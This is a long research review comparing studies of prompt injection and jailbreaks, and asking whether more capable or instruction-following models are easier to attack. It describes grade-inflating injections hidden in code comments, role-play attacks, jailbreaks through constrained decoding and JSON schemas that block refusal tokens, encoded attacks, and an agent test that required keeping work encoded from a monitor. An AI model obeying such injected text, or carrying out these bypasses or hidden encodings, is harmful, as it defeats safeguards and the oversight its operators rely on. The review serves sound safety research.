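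Google's older Flan-T5 models don't fit the trend. The 3-billion-parameter version ranked as well as the much larger Llama-3.1-8B without attacks, and attacks on it succeeded only 3.3% of the time. Yin and colleagues suspect that its architecture, in which one component reads the whole input before another starts to write, explains the low rate. This is a hypothesis, because Flan-T5 was also trained differently from the newer models.

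Flan-T5 might also ignore injections because it handles unfamiliar instructions badly, even if it does familiar tasks well. It couldn't produce a ranked list in the required format even without an attack, and Yin and colleagues left that task out of its average. A model can evidently do the user's task well without obeying injected text, but Flan-T5 doesn't show that a good general instruction follower would be just as safe.

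### Grading students' programs

*The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest recent claim. The researchers had nine models grade students' programs in four programming languages, after hiding instructions in places that don't affect how a program runs, such as comments. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the grade by more than 15% of the total marks. Of the 17 types of attack they tried, the most effective told the model to take on a different role.

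Sahoo and colleagues conclude that models that follow instructions better tend to grade worse under attack. They attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using people's ratings of their answers. They argue that RLHF teaches models to satisfy whoever is giving instructions, even at the expense of the evidence.

Their results table lists the role-play attack's success rate against each model and how far that rate is above the average for all attacks on that model. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the average, which is in the last column here for the six models whose size is public.

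| Model | Parameters (billions) | Role-play attack | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 294 | 95.8% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 89.0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 92.2% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 97.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 | 77.7% | 38.8% |

The table doesn't show the inverse scaling that the paper reports. Across all attacks, the three larger models average 28% and the three smaller ones 41%. Even for the role-play attack, the larger models average 72% and the smaller ones 89%.

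The causal claim about human feedback has even less support. Testing it would require comparing a model before and after that training, and none of the nine models was tested both ways. The main results don't include a score for instruction following either. The role-play attack's success rate ranged from 29.5% to 97.1% across the nine models, and having had instruction tuning can't explain that difference because all of them had it.

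The attack worked 29.5% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compared with 71.6% on the full GPT-5. Sahoo and colleagues say the rate is low because the smaller model doesn't understand the attack. But the same attack worked 77.7% of the time on Llama-3.2, a far weaker model with 3 billion parameters. If Llama-3.2 can understand the instruction, GPT-5 mini surely can too, so it more likely understood and didn't comply.

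The results also depend on details unrelated to a model's general ability. The role-play attack worked on GPT-5 for 91.0% of programs in C++ and 60.1% in Java. The success measure also depends on the original grades, because a program that already has 90 marks out of 100 can't gain more than 15. An attacker therefore has fewer chances to succeed against a lenient grader. *The Compliance Paradox* still shows that capable models can give very wrong grades when a student's program contains injected instructions.

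### Studies that find small models more prone

Other work suggests the opposite. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on writing compliance paperwork from documents containing injections. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, 83.8% on Mistral-7B, 55.8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, by far the newest of the five. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted four types of injection at least 95% of the time, so other types must account for most of its 10.7%.

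That's a large difference, and it is unlikely to be because Claude Sonnet 5 is bad at following instructions. But the comparison can't show that size or skill protects a model, because the three small models come from different developers than the two large ones and are older than Claude Sonnet 5. Small models from different developers also differ widely. In *INFUSE*, injections against agents succeeded 41.9% of the time on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 33.8% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 8.4% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

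Heverin, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematically Analysing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures*, also report that smaller models are generally more vulnerable. They tried four prompts on each of 36 models, and 56% of the 144 attempts succeeded. Despite the title, these were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, since the user directly asked for malicious code under an innocent pretext. An attempt counted as a success if the lead researcher judged the code usable or adaptable.

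The evidence about size is limited. None of the 36 models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the study compares small models with very small ones. Several were the same model stored at different numerical precision, so there were fewer than 36 distinct models. A regression on size and model type predicted with 86% accuracy whether a model would be vulnerable to at least one prompt. But 31 of the 36 models were, so predicting that every model was vulnerable would also be right 86% of the time. Heverin and colleagues say that neither factor strongly drives vulnerability in this regression, although their summary describes size as the primary factor.

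A correlation between a standard instruction-following score and injection success, across many recent models, would be much more useful. Recent studies mostly rely on other evidence. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* links helpfulness to vulnerability using ROUGE-L, which measures how far a response's wording overlaps with a reference text. A model that follows an instruction perfectly can still score low if it uses different words from the reference. The study also compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, against which every attack succeeded, with models trained specifically to resist injection, so that training could account for much of the difference.

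*BASIS* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.99 between injection success and its Instruction Robustness Score. The score comes from a detector of successful injections, run on the same attacks, so despite its name it is a second measure of vulnerability rather than a measure of how well a model follows instructions.

### What a comparison of sizes can show

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of these problems. A developer usually trains all the models in a family on similar data with similar methods, so size is more likely to explain a difference between them than it is to explain a difference between a small Llama and a large Claude.

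In *The Compliance Paradox*, whether larger models appear more vulnerable depends on which models are compared. In both pairs of closely related models, the role-play attack worked better on the larger one, with success rates of 71.6% for GPT-5 and 29.5% for GPT-5 mini, and 97.1% for Llama-3.1 and 77.7% for the smaller Llama-3.2. Across the six open models, however, the larger ones were more resistant on average.

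The pairs are the better evidence about the effect of size, but two pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The ranking study covered four sizes of Gemma-3 and five of Qwen3, and the effect of size still differed between the two families.

A trend within a model family also doesn't carry over to other attacks. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, larger Qwen3 models obeyed one embedded instruction more often. But in the ranking study, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose the injected passage 99.6% of the time when the injection named the answer and 3.3% of the time when it redefined relevance. Since success rates can vary this much between attacks on a single model, a rising rate for one attack is weak evidence that the family becomes easier to attack as model size increases.

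Size is also only a proxy for instruction following. A larger model knows more facts, writes better German and keeps track of longer prompts, and any of these could change how it responds to an injection. A better-controlled experiment would test one model at several stages of instruction tuning, using the same injections and a standard measure of instruction following each time. The comparison of OpenAI's three 175-billion-parameter models roughly does this, and the later models resisted injections better. The contest's results for models trained on human ratings suggest the opposite.

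Such an experiment would also have to vary how clearly the user states the task. *BASIS* tested six instruction-tuned models with six levels of task instruction. It suggests that the ability to follow instructions helps larger models keep to the task when the task instruction is strong, with explicit boundaries and reminders of what to do. If so, better instruction following could make a model safer when the prompt is carefully written, but easier to divert when it isn't.

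## Does skill at structured output make a model easier to attack?

A required format is another kind of instruction. Developers want models that can fill in any form their software needs, and an attacker can design a form that is harmful to fill in. Such attacks often succeed, but whether they succeed because the model is skilled at structured output depends on how it came to produce the format.

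A model can learn in training to follow schemas, just as it learns to follow other instructions. Constrained decoding can instead force the format on any model, skilled or not. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a product that combines the two. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o on complicated schemas, after which it scored 93% on the company's benchmark for matching them, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4. Adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%.

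Before the model picks each token, the constrained-decoding software sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{forced}}(t) = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} P(s)} \ \text{ if } t \in A, \qquad P_{\text{forced}}(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$, and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens. Suppose a model would start its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 98% of the time and with a curly bracket 1% of the time. If the grammar allows only the curly bracket, the bracket's probability rises from 0.01 to 1, and the model can't refuse.

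When an attacker forces the output into JSON, even a model that is terrible at JSON will write the required bracket, so a successful attack is weak evidence about the model's own skill with formats. If the attacker only asks for the format, the model has to produce it unaided, and a success is more relevant to whether that skill makes a model easier to attack.

### Formats that software forces

Cisco tested OpenAI's structured output feature within hours of its release in August 2024. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers 12.44% of the time when asked plainly. With a schema written for the attack, the rate was 52.89%, or 4.25 times as high. With function calling, an interface in which the model fills in the inputs to a piece of software, it was 15.78%. So a structured interface alone added about three percentage points, and most of the increase came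 from the contents of the attack schema.

Under attack, the model still refused 30.2% of the time, which it could do because OpenAI lets it decline an unsafe request instead of filling in the schema. Cisco doesn't name the model, and OpenAI's feature both trains models on schemas and forces their output to match. The test therefore can't show how much the model's own skill at structured output contributed.

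*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied forced formats much more thoroughly, on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4o judged that the answer gave specific harmful content that fulfilled the request. The paper's simpler attack puts the harmful request in the schema, so the model only has to continue fluently from there. It succeeded 95.8% of the time on average across three widely used commercial models. A filter that checked the schema cut this to 7.9%.

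Their stronger attack splits the request between the prompt and the schema. Neither half looks harmful, and the model has to work out what they mean together. Its average success rate across five benchmarks ranged from 94.3% to 99.5% on four flagship 2025 models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-4o, the attack still worked 75.8% of the time when a filter checked the prompt and schema together.

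The study left out Anthropic's models because the company's interface didn't then offer constrained decoding with a JSON schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta of this feature in November 2025, and it became generally available in February 2026. The company's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, lists support for models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5.

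Comparing the two attacks helps test whether skill at structured output makes a model easier to attack, because one attack demands much more of the model than the other. These are their success rates without a filter. The Llama figures come from 50 requests in one benchmark, and the others are averages across five benchmarks.

| Model | Simpler attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 24% |
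| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% |

The simpler attack works on all three models, while the stronger attack works much better on the more capable ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that the weaker models sometimes failed to piece together the request. Success here therefore rises with reasoning ability rather than skill at structured output, since the software handles the format in every case. The rise also seems to stop among the most capable models, as GPT-5's average of 94% is slightly below GPT-4o's.

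The researchers also say that more capable models give more dangerous answers once an attack succeeds. That's plausible, but they scored answer quality for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those scores can't show a trend across models.

*Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used constrained decoding differently. Over many queries, its method identifies the wordings a model uses to refuse and blocks them. The model needs little skill beyond being able to answer the request. The researchers tested five open models and counted an attempt as successful if a classifier judged the answer harmful, without checking whether the answer was accurate. Success rates were 95% to 99% on two benchmarks and 66% to 76% on the third.

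Model size made almost no difference. From the 7- to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, success rose by at most three percentage points on any benchmark. From Qwen's 7- to its 14-billion-parameter version, it fell by two or three points on two benchmarks and rose by two on the other.

These results may not be easy to reproduce. Zhang, Li and colleagues say that the method doesn't work in practice because the software it relies on lacks a necessary feature. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, got it to run on requests for malicious code. It succeeded about 30% of the time on average across five open models, whereas simply asking succeeded 55% of the time. It also worked less well on larger models, succeeding 16% of the time on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and 42% on the 7-billion-parameter version.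 Zhang, Lu and Li were testing a rival to their own attack, with different requests and a different judge, so their results don't refute the original numbers.

Their own attack is the most informative of the forced-format attacks because the grammar it imposes contains nothing harmful. The software forces the model to write valid Python. A refusal in English isn't valid Python, so the model has to write a program of some kind. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the code did what was requested. The table averages results from two benchmarks.

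| Model | Harmful, no forced format | Harmful, forced code | Does what was asked, forced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61% | 92% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 84% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 83% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 53% | 32% |

When forced to answer in code, the larger model gives harmful answers more often than the smaller one in only one of the three pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder already gave harmful answers much more often without the forced format, and forcing it raised that model's rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 55 for the smaller model, so the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

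The last column, however, shows that in each pair, a larger share of the bigger model's harmful answers did what was asked. This share rises from about 65% to 75% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from about 57% to 60% for GPT-5. This supports the shared-ability claim for execution, but not the claim that bigger models are easier to attack.

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 53% of the time in this study and 94% in the study of split requests, but the studies used different requests and judges, so the figures aren't comparable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in rarely used languages were counted as successful 96.0% of the time when a program looked for keywords, and 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the same kind of attack by stricter rules.

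### Formats that a prompt requests

*BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) is the clearest test of a format that the attacker only requests. It gives the model a short piece of code that defines a data structure and asks what the code would produce. Running the code is harmless, but to answer, the model has to invent contents for the data structure, and those contents are what the attacker wants. The attack therefore requires the model to read code, imagine its result and fill in a schema without constrained decoding.

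The researchers tried this on 13 models with JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests in ten categories. An attempt counted as a success if the model didn't refuse and its answer was specific enough to act on. Three people checked the labels and nearly always agreed. The average success rate was 89%. It was about 98% on the seven open models the researchers ran themselves and 78% on the six they reached through a provider's service.

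The attack's success rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The attack succeeded every time on Mistral and Zephyr, which have 7 billion parameters each, and on Kimi-K2, which has a trillion. On Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion, it succeeded 89% of the time. Because the rate was already 100% on the smallest models, *BreakFun* couldn't have detected an upward trend among most of the 13 models. It does show that the skill the attack exploits is common even in small models.

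The lowest rate was 25%, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 87% on Anthropic's smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku. Sonnet was surely no worse at reading code, but it may have refused more often, or Anthropic may have run stronger filters around it.

The researchers also tested CodeAttack, an older method that places the harmful request inside code for the model to complete. It has three variants, named after ways of storing data in a program. The averages below cover only the twelve models on which both methods could run, so they exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

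| Attack | Seven models run locally (7 to 20 billion parameters) | Five models reached through a service |
|---|---|---|
| BreakFun | 97% | 89% |
| CodeAttack, string | 40% | 30% |
| CodeAttack, queue | 47% | 29% |
| CodeAttack, stack | 41% | 76% |

Two of the CodeAttack variants worked better on the local models, but the stack variant worked much better on the other models. These include two very large models, Ernie-4.5 and Kimi-K2, and three commercial ones of undisclosed size. A researcher who tried only the stack variant might have concluded that capable models are more vulnerable to structured prompts, while trying only one of the other variants would have suggested the opposite. The results wouldn't firmly support either conclusion, because the two groups of models also differ in their safety training and filters.

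Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas removed one part of their prompt at a time and retested three of the local models to find out which part mattered. The full prompt succeeded 94% of the time. The rate fell to 35% without the schema, 72% without the request for step-by-step reasoning, and 86% without the innocent introduction.

The schema is therefore the most important part, but some of its effect comes from its field names. When the researchers kept the structure and replaced those names with neutral labels, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. The models often still filled in the schema, but with harmless content. So roughly half of the 59 percentage points that the schema adds come from its structure, and the other half from names that hint at what the attacker wants.

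This experiment shows that the schema contributes to the attack. It doesn't show that skill with schemas contributes, which would require comparing models that differ in that skill. The researchers also limit their claim to a weakness in how models reason about code. They exclude JSON and YAML, another plain-text data format, because a computer can't execute either, so the best study of a requested format doesn't cover JSON, the format developers request most.

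They also built what they call a diagnostic probe, though it looks like a defence. A second model copies out all the ordinary text in a prompt and then judges whether any of it is harmful. Gemma 3 12B flagged 100% of the attack prompts with this copying step and 70% without it. Qwen3 8B improved from 62% to 87%, and Ministral 8B from 50% to 91%. Asking for the same careful reasoning without the copying helped much less. With the full procedure, the three models also wrongly flagged between 3% and 12% of harmless but ambiguous requests. Nobody has tested it on harmless prompts with large schemas, where false alarms are most likely.

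Two of these judges were also among the models attacked. Gemma 3 flagged 70% of the attack prompts as harmful when asked to judge them, but gave harmful answers to 97% when asked to respond. For Qwen3, the figures were 62% and 100%. The schema made the harm harder to detect, but both models could still recognise it in most of the prompts they answered.

### Testing the skill itself

No published study appears to have measured how well many models follow schemas and checked whether format attacks succeed more often against the better ones. Such a study would need to measure schema following without constrained decoding, because software that guarantees the format hides the differences between models. It would also need attacks that fail often enough for success rates to differ between models.

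A good first test might compare an older GPT-4 with the GPT-4o version trained to follow schemas. OpenAI reports that the older model scored below 40% at following schemas and the newer one scored 93%. If skill at structured output makes models vulnerable, the newer model should give in more often to attacks that request a format in the prompt. Testing GPT-4o just before and just after its training on schemas would be a better comparison.

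*When Grammar Guides the Attack* uses a structured-output benchmark only to check whether a defence called circuit breakers has side effects. The defence trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce something harmful. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rate of the simpler attack from 84% to 32%. On JSONSchemaBench, which tests whether outputs fit a given schema, the defended model scored the same as the original at two of four difficulty levels, two points lower at one, and six points higher at the hardest.

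So a model can become much harder to attack through a schema while staying about as good at producing valid output. This is evidence against a tight link between skill at structured output and vulnerability to these attacks. But both models ran with constrained-decoding software, so the scores may reflect the software more than the models. The defence was also incomplete, because the attack still succeeded 78% of the time when Zhang, Li and colleagues combined the schema with a jailbreak in the prompt.

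### A gap in safety training

A simpler explanation for why format attacks work is that developers teach models to refuse in ordinary prose, and may give them few or no examples of declining inside a program or a JSON record. This is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, applied to formats. In a case study of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that switching to JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal.

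The two explanations lead to different predictions. If skill at structured output itself makes a model vulnerable, a developer can remove the vulnerability only by making the model worse at structured output. If the vulnerability comes from a gap in the training examples, training on the right examples should remove it and leave the skill mostly intact.

Zhang, Lu and Li tested this on models that they forced to write code. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B extra safety training in two versions. The first taught it to prefer an English refusal to harmful code. The second also taught it to prefer harmless, unrelated code to harmful code, so that it had something safe to write when English wasn't available. These are the shares of requests that led to harmful answers:

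| Extra safety training | No forced format | Forced code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| English refusals | 5.4% | 77.4% |
| English refusals and harmless code | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Ordinary safety training made the model refuse almost every plain request, but barely helped when the software forced it to write code. Training that covered code nearly eliminated the problem. The researchers report only a minor loss on ordinary programming tests. The gap explanation predicts these results, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that skill at writing code makes the weakness unavoidable.

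The researchers tested the model on the same kind of attack they had trained it against, so the result doesn't show that the protection extends to JSON or to a prompt like *BreakFun*'s. The model also learned to write irrelevant code, which is safe but would confuse a user whose harmless request it had mistaken for a harmful one.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini seem to have closed part of this gap. When forced to write code, they often declined by writing a program that does nothing. But this was one fixed response, and when Zhang, Lu and Li changed the grammar to rule it out, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 55% to 70%. A model needs many ways to decline within a format, because an attacker who controls the grammar can remove any one of them.

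Under the gap explanation, a model's skill at structured output and its vulnerability could still increase together, because a developer who adds formats faster than safety examples will produce a more vulnerable model. But developers can change how they divide their effort between the two.

More training can't help, though, when the grammar leaves the model no harmless option. If a schema dictates the words of an answer, even a model with perfect judgement will write them. The problem then has to be fixed in the decoding software. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose reserving refusal tokens that no user's grammar can block.

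## Do weak models escape complex attacks because they cannot carry them out?

The attack that split a request between a prompt and a schema usually failed on Llama-3-8B, apparently because the model was not capable enough to carry it out. If this is a general effect, attacks without a schema, such as encoded messages, should also tend to fail on weak models. Some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from 2023.

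### Both directions in one experiment

Wei and colleagues tried about 30 jailbreaks on GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They sorted the answers by hand into refusals, harmful responses, and "unclear" answers, which were usually off topic or based on a misunderstanding of the request. They didn't grade accuracy, so an answer that engaged with the request counted as harmful even if the information in it was useless.

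In this table, whatever is missing from 100% is refusals, apart from rounding.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unclear | GPT-4, harmful | GPT-4, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Role play | 97% | 0% | 75% | 6% |
| Encoded request and answer | 3% | 91% | 34% | 0% |
| Strongest combined attack | 3% | 97% | 94% | 3% |

The strongest attack required a model to decode the request, follow several rules about how to answer, and then encode the answer. GPT-4 usually managed this. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only one harmful answer out of 32, but it never refused, so its safety training played no visible part in protecting it. If Wei and colleagues had counted every answer except a refusal as a success, the attack's success rate would have been 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97% on GPT-4, which would have hidden the weaker model's failure to carry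 out the attack.

They also applied every attack to one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-3.5 Turbo got it wrong under the combined attack and under every version of the encoding, while GPT-4 got it right each time. The models had no reason to refuse the question, so the wrong answers are good evidence that the weaker model couldn't do what those attacks required, although this is only one question.

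Role play shows the opposite pattern. Pretending to be an immoral character takes so little skill that both models could easily do it, and the weaker one complied more often. Another role-play attack worked on 66% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none with GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests under the role play in the table, and even refused to name the unicorn. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. All three models can surely play a role, so the differences probably reflect how their developers trained them to refuse.

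Lack of skill doesn't explain all the other attacks that failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo. One attack required models to reassemble a request from fragments, and it worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues count it among the attacks too complex for the weaker model, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the unicorn question correctly when it was split into fragments. It also refused 53% of the harmful requests, compared with 38% for GPT-4. Extra refusals account for about 15 points of the 25-point gap in success rates, and extra unclear answers account for the other 10.

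GPT-3.5 Turbo's limited ability to carry out complex attacks did not protect it from someone willing to try several. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on it, and the same was true of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

Even GPT-4 struggled with a different code, which replaces each letter with another. When Wei and colleagues used it, 62% of the model's answers were unclear. They suggested that a later model might read this code reliably, which would give attackers a disguise that had been useless before.

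### Jailbreaks that spoil the answer

A model that understands an attack and complies with it may still give a worse answer than it normally would, a loss of quality called the jailbreak tax. Souly and colleagues saw this when they tried to reproduce a published claim that 43% of harmful requests jailbreak GPT-4 when translated into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 did answer, but its full answers were generally empty or incoherent.

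To check their Dolphin result on a safety-trained model, Souly and colleagues applied the same 37 jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from the MMLU exam and gave them to GPT-4o. Again, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower its score more. They argue that GPT-4o had no reason to refuse harmless questions, so any loss must come from reduced ability. That is mostly right, but a model may refuse a harmless question because the jailbreak around it looks suspicious, as Claude v1.3 did with the unicorn.

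Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more rigorously. Few people can judge whether a model's instructions for a bomb are correct, and nobody can say how much better they would have been without the jailbreak. The researchers therefore took questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They told or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, and then jailbroke them. Their measure is

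$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{normal}}$ is the model's accuracy before it was taught to refuse, and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered under the jailbreak. Refusals don't lower $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$, so the tax measures how well the model carries out the task separately from whether it complies.

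The tax, or the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied greatly between attacks. An attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy in school mathematics by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Attacks that show the model many examples of compliance, or that retrain it, reduced accuracy very little. Jailbreaking a model therefore does not have to make it much less accurate.

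Nikolić and colleagues also tested a developer's own safety training. They reworded math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Two rewriting attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks tested. To check whether the odd wording caused the drop, the researchers compared these results with those for problems about unicorns and magic potions.

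The rewriting attack that greatly reduced Llama's accuracy in mathematics was also among the most effective in Souly and colleagues' test, where a high score is supposed to mean a useful answer. The conflict probably comes from the scoring, since Souly and colleagues' grader passed nearly all of Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues' deliberately wrong answers. A rewritten request can easily produce a fluent, detailed answer to a slightly different question, which would score highly with the grader even though it would be wrong for the original math problem.

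The two studies also differ on whether more successful jailbreaks do more damage to a model's performance. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, but they tested only eight attacks. The other study found a loose tendency across 37 attacks, which could easily not appear in a sample of eight.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger Claude models less than that of weaker ones. They used harmless questions from five benchmarks covering graduate-level science, biology facts, virology, laboratory protocols and gene cloning. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the text with a code, and the other nine use methods such as role play. Most of the 28 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards, either for its bug bounty programme or as professional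 testers.

An attacker can also choose how to word the question, and the best wording depends on the model. The researchers therefore tried ten wordings for each combination of jailbreak, benchmark and model and kept the best score. The next table shows each model's accuracy on two of the five benchmarks, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. It also shows the share of normal accuracy that each model lost, averaged across all five benchmarks. The averages for the four middle rows are calculated from the published accuracies.

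| Model | Science, normal | Science, jailbroken | Biology facts, normal | Biology facts, jailbroken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 11% |
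| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 7.7% |

The loss shrinks at every step. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beats a Sonnet 4.5 that hasn't been jailbroken on all five benchmarks. Much of its remaining 7.7% loss comes from the gene-cloning benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four was about 3.5%. The cloning benchmark seems to have 33 questions, since every normal score on it is a multiple of 1/33, so each question changes the score by about three points.

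Attacks written in code provide the most direct evidence that a model needs a minimum level of ability to carry out a complex attack. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models on the science questions and checked whether each model had decoded the text. Decoding success correlated strongly with precision on the task (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role-play and other attacks without a code also reduced Haiku 4.5's performance considerably, but for Sonnet 4 and more capable models the loss was usually below 10%. A few codes were hard for every model.

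The average loss may understate how badly the weaker models did. When the wording called for two turns, the disguised question came first and the answer choices followed in plain text, so a model that hadn't understood the question could still guess. On four-choice science questions, guessing would give it 25% accuracy, which for Haiku 4.5 would count as a loss of 61% rather than 100%.

Instruction following also made a difference. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the bare question most often gave the best score. For Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the best score most often came from telling the model to decode everything before answering. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models couldn't make use of such multi-step instructions. This supports the shared-ability claim quite directly, because a user with a difficult but honest task would give the same sort of instruction.

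### Reasoning, length and long tasks

Jailbreaks hurt reasoning more than recall. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the science questions and 12.0% on the biology facts. The researchers estimated how much reasoning each benchmark demands by comparing normal accuracy with and without a chance to reason first. Reasoning added 25 percentage points on the science questions and one point on the biology facts.

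Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models tended to show larger losses on benchmarks that demanded more reasoning. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern. A floor effect would produce this result, because a model that can't decode a question never gets to reason about it. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern in the other models suggestive, since it rests on five benchmarks that differ in many other ways.

Longer jailbreaks also tended to come with larger losses in performance. The number of tokens a jailbreak added to the input had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss, while the strangeness of the added text didn't predict it at all. The extra text may use up some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

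In a preliminary test, the researchers gave an AI agent 30 open-ended biology research tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. The model was a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%. On single questions, they reported that jailbreaks lowered the same model's score by 8% to 15%. Long tasks have more steps that the model can get wrong, and the same may be true of a robot's plan.

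The 40% figure is rough because the jailbreaks differed so much, with one lowering the agent's score by 1.7% and another by 75.6%. The test also required the agent to keep its work encoded so that a monitor couldn't read it, but the agent did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the encoding. The loss might therefore be more than 40% if an attacker insisted on full secrecy, or less if the attack were designed for agents.

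The strongest attack in the study usually got past Anthropic's filters and took away very little of the models' accuracy on ordinary questions.

### What the Claude results can show

The study measures how well a model works after it has been jailbroken, not how often jailbreaks succeed, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current filters. So the results are evidence about understanding and execution, but they don't show whether Opus 4.6 complies with harmful requests more or less often than Haiku 4.5. An attacker who jailbreaks Opus 4.6 will get much better work from it than from Haiku 4.5.

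Jailbroken accuracy on the science questions rises from 39.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 87.3% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, a factor of 2.23. If harmful tasks behaved like these questions, then by the condition in the earlier section on shared abilities, Opus 4.6 would have to comply about 55% less often than Haiku 4.5 to keep the attacker's overall success from rising. If they behaved like the biology facts, it would have to comply about 37% less often.

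The smaller tax accounts for a factor of 1.56 in the 2.23. The remaining factor of 1.43 comes from Opus 4.6 being better at science even without a jailbreak. Attackers would therefore gain from better models even if the tax were the same for all of them.

These measurements don't perfectly separate ability from compliance. Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures, but Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers as a share of all questions. If a model in the second study refused a harmless question because of the suspicious text around it, that would count as a loss of ability.

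The models and the four researchers all come from Anthropic, which might like to show that its best models are hard to confuse. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers of frontier models not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe, which makes Anthropic's own job harder. They withheld the full jailbreaks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test. They also had to assume that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones.

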